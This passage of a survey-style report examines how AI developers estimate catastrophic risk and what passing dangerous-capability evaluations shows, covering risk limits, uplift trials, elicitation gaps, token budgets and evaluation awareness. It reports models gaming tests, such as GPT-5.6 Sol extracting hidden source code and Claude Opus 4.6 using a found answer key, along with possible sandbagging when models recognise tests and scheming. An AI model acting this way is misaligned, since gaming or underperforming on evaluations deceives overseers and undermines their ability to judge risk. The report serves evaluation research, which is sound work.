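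AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall in risk came from the method, because the experts' ranges were narrower than those in the no-AI estimates and left out some of the largest losses, which lowered the average.

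Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assume that attackers can use the AI system freely, so the figures do not estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. The models also leave out most of what defenders might do in response, and the nine scenarios modelled do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. The researchers think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as finding the stages of an attack where AI helps most and where defenders should therefore concentrate.

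Ransomware is also one of the easier risks to estimate, because there have been many past attacks. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium-processing plant, there is no existing rate of attacks for AI to increase, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing a figure is then a different and harder problem. The same problem arises with an AI system escaping human control.

*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. To calculate it, a company would multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The paper also proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of the system may contribute. If harm is measured in a common unit, a company could add up risks from different areas, which capability thresholds do not allow. But expected harm is the same for a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000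 people as for one certain death, and many people would find the first much worse. Dutch nuclear regulators, for example, require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. Murray and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to release a model may therefore also want to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

### How far the comparison with drugs and aircraft holds

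Regulators have set numerical limits for aircraft and some drugs, which suggests that they could do the same for AI. Some participants at the Paris meeting doubted this, because frontier models are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. The comparison works fairly well for common harms from an AI product with one purpose, but much less well for rare attacks with a general-purpose model.

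Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no single named use. A company can make its model more like a drug in this respect by offering it only to vetted customers for a stated purpose. Koessler and colleagues do not think that a model's many uses rule out a limit on risk. Courts already have to decide which consequences of an act a person is responsible for, and regulators could likewise specify which harms from AI count toward the limit.

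Drug companies can count side effects among thousands of patients, and aviation regulators had long accident records. Nuclear engineers had few serious accidents to count, so they estimated the chance of one by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Murray and colleagues' step-by-step models of cyberattacks take the same approach, but the rates are harder to estimate because hackers rarely publicise their failures, whereas engineers can observe thousands of pumps. There are hardly any cases of biological attacks to count. AI fraud is common enough that investigators can count cases and estimate a rate, as drug companies do with side effects.

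Estimates for aircraft also rely on failures being largely independent. If one aircraft's pump breaks, the pumps on other aircraft don't break as a result, though a software fault can affect every aircraft that runs the same software. AI safeguards can also fail for many people at once, because someone who finds a way round them can publish it. In the invented example, 1 of the 100 attempts got help. If one attacker published a trick that worked for everyone, all 100 could get help, and the risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

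Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit covers failures of the aircraft, not hijackings. Raman and colleagues describe how US aviation regulators deal with misuse by controlling access, screening staff and guarding against unauthorised activity. The limit is therefore a poor precedent for putting a number on the risk of deliberate attacks. Attackers also respond to what defenders do, so an estimate can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Murray and colleagues give the example of Clop, a ransomware group that used to steal and lock victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. Drug regulation offers a closer parallel because the FDA considers the misuse of opioids, though it uses judgement rather than a fixed numerical limit.

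Opioids also harm people who were never prescribed them, and a reactor can harm neighbours who buy no electricity from it. Both are regulated, so harm to non-users does not prevent regulation. The comparison between AI and nuclear power holds in this respect, although a reactor mostly endangers people who live nearby. Behrens and Özcan note that the effects of an AI disaster could cross national borders. One country's regulator might then be accepting a risk on behalf of people in many others, which raises questions of consent that setting a numerical limit would not resolve.

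A drug's benefits are also easier to measure than those of a general-purpose AI model. A trial can show how many patients recover and how many suffer side effects, and the two can often be compared in the same units of life and health. A general-purpose model might speed up a cancer trial, draft emails and help someone learn Spanish. A company can measure some of these benefits for particular customers, but there is no agreed way to total them and weigh them against a small chance of catastrophe. A regulator could still set a limit on the risk, but its choice would depend partly on a rough judgement of what the model is worth.

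### Measuring risk against rivals

Even a reliable estimate of a model's risk wouldn't settle whether to release the model until someone had decided what to compare that risk with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Google DeepMind's policy lets the company justify a release by how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models.

There is a good argument for comparing a new model's risk with that of existing ones. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one protects few people and loses whatever good it would have done. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight models with existing tools and closed models, and reserving the most intensive checks for those that go beyond the best closed models. But the paper warns that a comparison at the time of release cannot show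 how much harm will follow, since people may retrain the model and weaken its protections.

If every company compares its model with its rivals', total risk can climb although each release looks acceptable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that existing models create a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and that each new model may raise the risk by up to 10% over the level at the time. After 24 releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is

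1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8

times what it was, or about 1 in 10,000. No company has broken the rule. If each release could instead add a fixed 1 in a million, the risk would take 90 releases to rise tenfold, but it would still have no ceiling.

Total risk can also rise when two companies release models at the same time. Suppose either model would raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000, and attackers have no preference between them. Each company can truthfully argue that its own model adds almost nothing, because attackers could use the other one. Both release, and the risk goes up by 1 in 1,000. If an attack follows, it would have happened even if only one company had released its model.

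Raman and colleagues at Berkeley call relying on existing models as a baseline a "slippery slope", especially for open weights. A company can withdraw a hosted model if it proves too dangerous, so the risk it adds to the baseline may be temporary. Published weights raise the baseline permanently, and the next company can then point to them to justify publishing its own. Raman and colleagues also object to using every available model as a baseline, because some have poor safeguards and can do serious harm.

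With a fixed baseline, all the small increases in risk since the baseline date count. OpenAI's threshold for biology, for instance, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. But the company may then have to hold back a model that adds almost nothing to the risk people face today. It could make both comparisons, using a recent baseline to estimate what its own release would change and the fixed one to track how far the risk has risen overall.

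Someone would still have to divide a limit on total risk among companies, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among an aircraft's possible failures. No developer has the authority to do that for its rivals. If existing models already accounted for all the permitted risk, a regulator could make room for a new one by ordering a company to withdraw an old one, but this would not work for a model whose weights had been published.

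## What passing a dangerous-capability evaluation shows

However a company sets its capability thresholds, it then has to find out whether a new model crosses them. Evaluators test for the most dangerous abilities indirectly, because a direct test could cause the harm they fear, such as an epidemic. They test something safer that they hope is closely related, and infer from the result whether the model has the dangerous ability.

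### From a scenario to a verdict

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and take action if it succeeds.

In the earlier example, a model correctly answers 40 out of 100 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. The evaluators start from the fear that someone with little training in biology could use a model to produce a dangerous virus. They break this scenario into steps, look for one where amateurs usually get stuck, such as working out why an experiment has failed, and write questions to stand in for that step. To get the model's best performance, they reword their instructions, give it more time and a search tool, and perhaps retrain it to stop it refusing. They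 had set the threshold at 60 because practising virologists score about that, so they conclude that the model, with a score of 40, is below it.

Where to set the cut-off is a judgement. An amateur might get a lot of help from an adviser who is worse than an expert, so an expert's score may be too high a cut-off, even though it seems a natural choice.

### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

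Question sets like this one are inexpensive to run, so evaluators can repeat them on every new model. They mostly measure what a model knows. Agent tasks measure what it can do when given tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They work well for testing cyberattack capabilities because real attacks also take place on computers. In biology, somebody has to do the physical work, and neither kind of test shows whether a model would help that person succeed.

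In an uplift trial, researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial on eight sets of biology tasks that people do at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For four of the sets, the researchers also had results from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three.

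The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. An uplift trial can therefore understate what a more skilled user would get from the same model. Uplift trials are also slow and expensive, so a company is unlikely to run a large one before every release.

### A pass on a system card

Developers usually report their evaluations in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes two biological and chemical thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as above CB-1 but below CB-2, so the model passed only on CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent Fable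 models.

Anthropic based its case for the CB-2 pass largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted toward that judgment. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic could argue more simply that it did not cross the threshold for automated research because it scored lower on every automated test of AI research than Mythos 5, which had not crossed it either. This reasoning is sensible as long as the verdict on the older model was right, since any mistake in that verdict carries over to the newer model's.

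Comparison also works less well when each model is a little better than the last. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Participants used the model on demanding research exercises, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

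thezvi agrees with that decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. If 15 working days is a pass, it isn't obvious whether 30 would be. Without a cut-off, the pass is a judgement by people who have seen a lot of test results. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check their verdict against a rule, and the company could keep finding reasons to pass each slightly better model.

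### The argument from inability

A pass is useful because, if it is correct, it makes several harder questions unnecessary. A model that cannot help make a weapon, even with good tools and a determined user, won't do so if someone tricks it, steals it or removes its safeguards. It also doesn't matter whether the model would tend to help if it could.

Inability is a strong argument for safety because the alternatives are difficult to establish. Filters have to withstand every trick that users invent, and nobody knows how to prove that a model's intentions are good. Inability also covers every version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. If that model really can't replace a weapons expert, neither version can.

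In 2025, Google DeepMind used an argument from inability to address the risk that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model would scheme, or secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, credits the company with a clear argument that doesn't require proving the model's good intentions. But the reviewers doubt that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both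 cases, somebody with access to an important system made one bad change without trying to hide it, and the usual checks didn't catch it.

Under the reviewers' definition, severe harm starts at $1 billion, so the damage from the CrowdStrike update would count but Knight's loss wouldn't. These incidents show that a model could fail every test of stealth and still be dangerous if it has access to the right system, because lacking an ability makes a model safe only from harms that require it. They don't show that Gemini could have caused such damage.

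Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list three other conditions for relying on a pass. First, the evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm. If they test only for help with viruses, they learn nothing from a pass about help with toxins. Second, any model capable of the real task must also be able to do the stand-in task used to test for it. A model that fails a quiz about failed experiments might still help someone avoid those failures by suggesting an easier method. Third, the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as anyone else could.

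The standard is lower for misuse. If the concern is criminals, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at getting the model to do dangerous work. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by retraining the model for the task, while the public can use only a monitored service. They lose most of that advantage if the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them. They may have no advantage over a government with its own specialists.

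If the worry is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, not just get more out of it than a human attacker could. The model might also find routes to harm that no person would think of. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify a claim to have come close to that limit.

Companies often use a pass to judge future models too. According to its outside reviewers, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an early-warning level, models the company develops before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. This assumption holds only if some easier ability appears before the dangerous one, early enough for the tests to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities might arrive together, perhaps because the same improvement in training produced them.

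They want regulators to make developers list these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Taken literally, this would probably halt much of today's development, since they also think nobody can justify many of the assumptions yet. The list is useful even to someone who wouldn't go that far, because it turns a vague doubt about testing into questions a developer can try to answer.

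### Why tests find a floor more easily than a ceiling

A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better elicitation.

The clearest example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) of a test underestimating a model's capability is GPT-4 Turbo. The model at first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model a better set-up, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who counted any score below 50% as a pass would have passed the model comfortably on the first test.

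Better set-ups will not solve the problem if a model is holding back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can is able to hide any finer ones it draws, and the evaluator cannot tell it from a model that really is weaker. A model that misses a distinction its evaluator draws will eventually give itself away. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on a model's behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating.

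The proof covers only a model's ability to tell inputs apart, which every task requires but which doesn't guarantee success. It doesn't estimate how likely models are to hold back. It does explain why putting more effort into testing the model may not help, because the evaluator can raise the floor only by becoming more discerning.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and deny that failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. If skilled people spent months trying to get a model to do something and failed, that would be good evidence that most criminals couldn't do it either. A few hours with a standard set of prompts would be much weaker evidence, and the difference can be quantified.

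### How much a pass should change someone's mind

Suppose a company thinks, before testing a model, that there is a 20% chance the model has a dangerous ability. The company's test detects the ability in 80% of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of models that don't.

Imagine 1,000 models for which all this is true. Of the 200 with the ability, the test catches 160 and passes 40. Of the 800 without it, the test flags 40 by mistake and passes 760. So 800 models pass, and 40 of them have the ability:

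40 / (40 + 760) = 5%

The pass has cut the chance from 20% to 5%. If the test detects the ability only 40% of the time, it passes 120 of the 200 dangerous models instead of 40:

120 / (120 + 760) ≈ 14%

The two passes would look the same on a system card. If the evaluation's detection rate were 5%, equal to its false-alarm rate, a pass would not change the 20% chance that the model has the dangerous capability.

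What a pass shows therefore depends on the test's detection rate, which developers rarely publish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains how to measure it. Evaluators run the test on a model they know has the ability and count how often the test reveals it. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, believes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report the results. Even a published rate could overstate how often the test would detect the ability in a new model, particularly if that model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

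Whether 5% is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if wrongly releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the company should release only when the odds against the model having the ability are at least 100 to 1, a chance of just under 1%. Neither pass meets that standard. A second pass on an independent test with 80% detection would lower the chance to about 1.1%, still slightly too high, and a third would lower it to about 0.2%.

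The tests have to be independent for this to work. If all three leave out a tool that the model needs, they will all miss the ability for the same reason, so passing all three shows no more than passing one. Kaur similarly warns that an expert who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

The company also has to estimate the starting figure of 20%. It might base this on how capable the previous model was and how much the new one has improved on other tests. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 17% after the better test and 39% after the worse one. So two people can accept the same result and reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

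### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants had goals but no protocols, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

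The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

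The finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with the models having no effect, but doesn't prove it, because there were only nine successes in total. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut people's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, slightly lower than the 40% chance of detection in the example above.

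The researchers combined the results from all five tasks, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that it helped at all. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3 times. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

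Other results also suggest the models gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI rated its help lower at the end than in the second week. For some laboratory skills, watching someone do them is probably more useful than reading a description.

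Whether this result counts as a pass depends on the rule. Under the standard the FDA once used for diabetes drugs, the upper end of the interval must be below the limit. The upper end here is 2.62, so a developer whose limit was a doubling could not claim a pass. By the formula for those drug trials, a trial of a model that made no difference would need about 87 completions to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. At this trial's completion rate, that would take about 1,500 novices, nearly ten times as many as took part.

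The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because the laboratory was already equipped and the researchers had split the work into separate tasks. But the participants weren't experts at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined person who was better at using the models might have got more from them.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Participants often struggled with the DNA task because the models gave them wrong sequences and materials, and later models may not make those mistakes. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Opus 5.5 as able to give meaningful help with known weapons. The 2025 trial is therefore not adequate grounds for releasing a 2026 model.

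### Rare failures in a billion uses

A real inability holds however many people use a model. Many passes describe something less absolute, such as a model that succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, or one that has the ability and nearly always refuses to use it. The number of uses then matters a great deal. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each time someone uses a model, the expected number of failures in a billion uses is

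1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

A test of 1,000 uses would have a 99.9% chance of finding none of them.

Kaur makes the same calculation for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 such requests, it has only a 0.5% chance of completing the set without giving one, so a clean result is strong evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result is 59%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 95%. The test is therefore good at finding common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. In practice it is somewhat weaker than this, because many requests in such sets are variations on each other. If each request had 24 close variants in the set, even a weak correlation between the answers could make the 520 requests equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

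A model that rarely succeeds at a dangerous task is more of a risk when users can quickly check its answers. Someone looking for a working computer exploit can ask thousands of times and run each answer to see if it works, whereas someone making a virus has to spend days in a laboratory to check a single answer. A low success rate is therefore more reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from a small test. A model's replies vary, so a request it refuses once may still have a small chance of succeeding. The researchers measured that chance for each request, then looked at how the highest chance grew as they tried more requests. They found that if *Q* is the highest chance among *n* requests, −ln *Q* tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time *n* grows tenfold.

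Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If *Q* is that chance, −ln *Q* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 5.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.9 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have a chance of about 1 in 49, which a developer could predict from only 1,000 apparently harmless requests.

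Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest requests in each test, and checked its predictions on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. In the example, that range would run from about 1 in 5 to 1 in 490. Such a forecast is imprecise, but much more informative than a report that the model gave no harmful answers. Across all their forecasts of this kind, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

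The method has been accurate only under favourable conditions. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. In most of the experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. Their forecasts never covered more than about 1,000 times as many requests as the test. To forecast a billion uses within that limit, a developer would have to test a million requests.

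A developer may also want to see what a rare failure looks like before it happens to a customer. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of producing realistic examples of rare behaviour without waiting for them to turn up by chance. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat simply sampling from the model until it produces some examples and then training a copy on them. For a one-in-a-million failure, the first example would take about a million samples on average.

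## How a dangerous system can pass

A dangerous model can pass an evaluation by luck, if a rare behaviour doesn't turn up in the sample. It can also pass because the testing is flawed, and then repeating the test will probably give the same wrong answer.

### Weak elicitation

A test score depends on the model and on the tools, instructions and computing time the evaluators gave it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability that leaves out the test conditions is a claim about a test set-up. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance evaluators got from a model and the best it could have given. GPT-4 Turbo's results on the software-flaw test were an early example of a large gap. Some of the most detailed recent measurements concern computing time.

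A model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many it may use on a task because tokens cost money. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The trend for leading models reached about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. If a company had set its safety threshold at 8 hours, a model on this trend would pass under the lower cap but not under the higher one.

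A token cap distorts the results of long tasks the most. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses millions of tokens to do an hour of human work, and billions to do a week of it. A cap of 50 million would therefore stop the agent long before it could finish a week's work, and the evaluators would record a failure. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a company that keeps the same cap may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

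*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger token budget raises scores much more on some tests than on others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models can do.

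AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra attempts raised scores by about 9 points when the models got no feedback, and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. Since exploits are much quicker to check than laboratory work, tight token budgets are probably a bigger problem for tests of hacking than for tests of biology.

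*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that extra computing eventually stopped improving performance for models from every period it examined. Evaluators can therefore raise the computing budget until the score stops rising, and AISI is working out the smallest sufficient budget for each test. Better tools or instructions might still improve the score after that.

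Evaluators who are worried only about criminals don't have to push a model to its limit. One company's policy promises to match its effort to draw out a model's capabilities to the resources of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave this promise a score of 75% and said the company should specify those resources. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford a level of effort that evaluators once thought was out of reach.

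### Gaps in coverage

Extra effort on a test doesn't help if the test leaves out the dangerous task. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. The model failed to complete it, but it got stuck in a section that involved ordinary computer systems, so AISI cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial ones. An attacker who already had access to the control system could skip that section.

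Evaluators can also miss a danger by testing each system separately. Suppose that an attack has three stages, and that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Model A succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two stages but never at the third. Model B succeeds 10% of the time at each of the first two and 90% at the third. On the whole attack, A always fails, and B succeeds with a probability of

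0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%

Both models look harmless. But someone who used A for the first two stages and B for the third would succeed with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

The same thing can happen when a user connects a model to a specialised tool, or already has the one skill the model lacks.

Scoring each stage separately would reveal the problem in this example. AISI does something similar in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, by recording how many steps a model completes. But evaluators can only score stages they have thought of. Outside testers might think of more if companies told them what was in the training data, since a model trained on a lot of material about a dangerous subject may have abilities the company didn't test.

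### Tests that run out

METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored cheating.

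Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it normally does, the estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, when METR discarded those attempts, and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

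Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model programs when it follows the rules. It is less suitable for judging danger, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, and extracting hidden code is itself a useful skill for a hacker.

The estimates are also unreliable because the tasks are too short. AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, even with the small token budget, so it could not estimate the limits of their abilities very precisely.

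To estimate a horizon, AISI fits a curve to a model's success rates. In a simple version, the odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are

(*H* / *t*)ᵇ

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 12-hour tasks, so that its odds of success are 4 to 1. If *b* is 1, its horizon is 48 hours. If *b* is 0.5, its horizon is 192 hours. Evaluators have to estimate *b* from shorter tasks, on which the model rarely fails, so a small error can change the horizon enormously.

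METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well have been right, but a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both done much better than AISI's trend predicted.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but these are expensive to run. In MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, models rebuild existing software. A recent model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

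### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run. During the run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put this awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models.

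A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 could often do this, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal workings, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026). It found them in about 26% of problems from one software test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

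*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families it compared, the newest model did best. But the models had been asked to look for tests, so these results don't show that they would do so unprompted or act on what they noticed.

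The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

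*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since a blatantly dangerous request may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. One model considered that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test probably required it to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it.

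If recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, it could seriously affect a release decision. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a company will accept a model that schemes in up to 10% of cases. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, so it passes. But if being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Evaluators would have to compare how the model behaves in settings that look like tests with how it behaves in settings that look like ordinary use, and for some dangers they can't simulate ordinary use convincingly.

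Recognising a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. For a test of dangerous abilities, the greater worry is that a model might recognise the test and do badly on purpose.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an Anthropic model because the model seemed to recognise the tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post, identifies the evaluator as Apollo and complains that Anthropic treated the episode as a footnote. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved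 in tests as it did with real users. The adjustment requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies have rarely, if ever, given to outside testers of their closed models.

### Too little time and access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers. Each level includes everything in the one before.

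| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Read its answers and reasoning, switch off its filters, and use a version without safety training | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and its safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Retrain it on their own data, and see how likely it was to choose each token | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
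| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

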